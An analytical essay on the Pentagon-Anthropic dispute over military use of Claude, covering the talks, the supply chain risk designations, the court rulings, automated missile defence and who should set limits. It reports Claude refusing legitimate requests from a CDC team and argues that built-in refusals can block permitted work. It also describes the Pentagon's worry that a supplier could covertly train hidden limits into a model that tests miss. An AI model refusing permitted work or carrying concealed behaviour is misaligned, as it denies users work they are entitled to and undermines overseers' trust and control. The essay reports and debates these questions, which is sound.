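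The talks went badly partly because of a hypothetical question from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the question to early December. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, but people familiar with the company's view say Anthropic offered an exception for missile defence.

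*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post account carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the meeting to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summarised Amodei's answer as saying that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic called that summary "patently false" and told Semafor that every draft of its contract language had allowed missile defence.

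Michael has described the exchange in two ways. In a declaration to the California court, he said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to a red line. On a podcast in March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled raising a Chinese hypersonic missile and getting the answer, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." The podcast version supports Anthropic's claim that it was willing to allow missile defence. Both accounts could be true if the company offered the exception later, or if the call was meant for uses nobody had foreseen.

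If Amodei did suggest a telephone call during a missile attack, Michael had good reason to be alarmed, because nobody would have time to negotiate with a supplier. A written exception would solve that problem. On 24 February, Amodei told Hegseth in person that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

### The deadline

By then, another grievance had arisen over US forces' capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic employee had asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, what part the model had played. According to Albergotti, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

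At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but gave the company until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats fit together badly, because the designation treats Claude as too dangerous to use, while forcing the company to supply it treats it as essential. Even if a military fears a product because it depends on it, taking the product by force would not make it more reliable.

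Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

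### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
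| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the first designation. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael linked to the company's statements in the press. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

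According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, the Pentagon then cited a different risk, that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a model before delivery and the Pentagon's tests might miss them. This argument has some technical basis, because even a few hundred tests can miss a rare fault. But any supplier's model could have the same fault, by accident or by design.

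In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found the concern reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract through training, so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In the majority's view, training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas said the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

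The majority also noted that Claude had already refused requests from government users. The example that government lawyers cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The example is weak evidence about Claude Gov, the version for national security work, but it shows that a model's built-in limits can interfere with legitimate work.

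Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs, and that the majority's reading would make a contractor accept a defense secretary's demands or risk this label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the ruling could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

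Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it declines. By early December there was no known decision on the request.

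For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms forbid "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted.

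### Ninety seconds

Michael's best argument against requiring human approval is that some attacks leave no time for it. His example was Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, which is meant to put American weapons in space. The United States might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, he said, and an operator might not be able to identify the target by eye. He considered an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space and be aimed at "something that's trying to get you".

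The 90 seconds is hypothetical, but the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had even less time, and its approval added almost no human control. People can exercise more control over an interceptor beforehand, by deciding when to switch it on, which areas it covers and which flight paths count as hostile.

Mistakes also do much less harm in missile defence than in a nuclear launch. Suppose a missile would kill 100,000 people and an interceptor has an even chance of stopping it, so firing at a real missile saves 50,000 lives on average. Suppose also that a mistaken shot destroys a rocket carrying seven astronauts. The table uses the same invented alarm figures as the earlier discussion of nuclear warning, in which a single alarm is real 1% of the time in quiet periods and 91% in a crisis.

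| Average result per alarm | Quiet times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by firing the interceptor | 500 | 45,500 |
| Lives lost if a mistake kills only the astronauts | About 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Lives lost if one mistake in 1,000 also starts a war that kills 10 million | About 9,900 | About 900 |
| Lives lost if the response is a nuclear launch, and any mistaken launch kills 10 million | 9.9 million | 900,000 |

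Launching nuclear weapons in retaliation would not save anyone under the incoming warheads, so speed is a far better argument for automatic interceptors than for automatic retaliation. But the risk of intercepting a rocket by mistake depends on who owns it. If it belongs to a nuclear-armed state, shooting it down could look like the start of a war. In quiet times, even a small chance of that would make automatic fire do more harm than good. In a crisis, the chance of war would have to exceed about 5% per mistake. This supports leaving the interceptors in manual mode most of the time, although a surprise attack might then get through. Automatically checking alarms against announced space launches would reduce the risk of mistakes in either mode.

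Michael's other example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Ships' defensive guns already do something similar, and the drones have nobody on board. The laser could mistake a light aircraft for a drone, so the case for automatic fire is stronger over an isolated base than beside an airport.

The argument is much weaker for attacks on people. A missile's path is evidence that it is attacking, whereas a person with a rifle may be a farmer or may surrender. There is also usually more time for a human to decide. A drone that hunts missile launchers may lose its target if it waits for approval, but the delay seldom puts the drone's owner in immediate danger. Close combat is the difficult exception, because soldiers may have only seconds to save themselves, but it is also where software would be least reliable at identifying threats.

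Speed alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed unrestricted use, since by Michael's account Anthropic offered exceptions for missiles and drone swarms. He objected that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might want from AI over the next 20 years. This is a fair complaint about a list of permitted uses, especially as the talks had already taken three months. But Anthropic's agreement ran for only two years, and the parties could have written a general exception for defence against objects with nobody on board. It is also unclear why an interceptor would need a language model, when specialised software has fired defensive weapons automatically for decades.

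### Who should decide?

The commander-in-chief and the military have the strongest claim to decide how American forces fight. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that such decisions belong to officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor who can withhold or alter essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If Anthropic may forbid autonomous weapons, another firm might forbid the use of its model to defend a country its owner dislikes. An officer who used several companies' models would also have to keep track of each company's rules.

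This argument depends on the public knowing enough to hold officials to account. The Pentagon has kept its new targeting doctrine private, and Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex. The argument also assumes that officials understand what they are using. A commander who has the authority to launch a weapon but doesn't know how its software fails may not have meaningful control of it.

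The best reason to listen to the supplier is its knowledge of the model. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. An aircraft maker similarly tells an air force how much weight a wing can bear, and a general's authority to order a heavier load does not change that limit.

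The comparison works for autonomous weapons but not for surveillance. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mostly about rights and democracy, and its engineers have no special authority on those subjects. A company may still refuse to sell something it thinks is wrong. Even on reliability, a supplier may overstate a danger to protect its reputation or understate one to win a contract. It also doesn't know how well the military's own procedures would catch the model's mistakes.

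A supplier also can't keep people in control by refusing if others will take its place. Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had all accepted "all lawful use". About a week earlier, officials had told the Washington Post that the other leading firms' agreement covered unclassified work and that only xAI had signed for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, who runs a competitor, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memorandum. But if that layer can block a request, it seems to "manipulate" the product in the D.C. Circuit's sense as much as Claude's training does, the main difference being that the Pentagon agreed to it.

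Suppliers could have more influence if they acted together, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic. But the Pentagon needs only one willing company, and continued Project Maven after Google left.

NSPM-11 includes a clause on ending contracts with firms that restrict how the government uses their AI. This is a milder remedy than the designation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, recommended something close to it during the dispute, telling the Washington Post that the solution was to cancel the contract. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A firm that knows the rule in advance can decide whether to bid, and its other customers have no reason to fear dealing with it. But a company with doubts about its model now has a reason to keep them quiet. Pentagon contracts could avoid this by requiring suppliers to disclose their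 test results and known failures. The Pentagon, not the supplier, would then decide what to do about them and record why.

*Congress* is the only one of the three that could set a rule for every supplier and every future defense secretary. Albergotti quotes Lawfare's objection that "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" was settling questions that Congress should decide. A law would be public and would also cover weapons that run on the military's own software, which no supplier's contract can restrict. But legislators are slow, and they know less about the technology than the companies do and less about operations than the commanders do. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reporting could give the government some of what the firms know without letting the firms decide how it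 fights.
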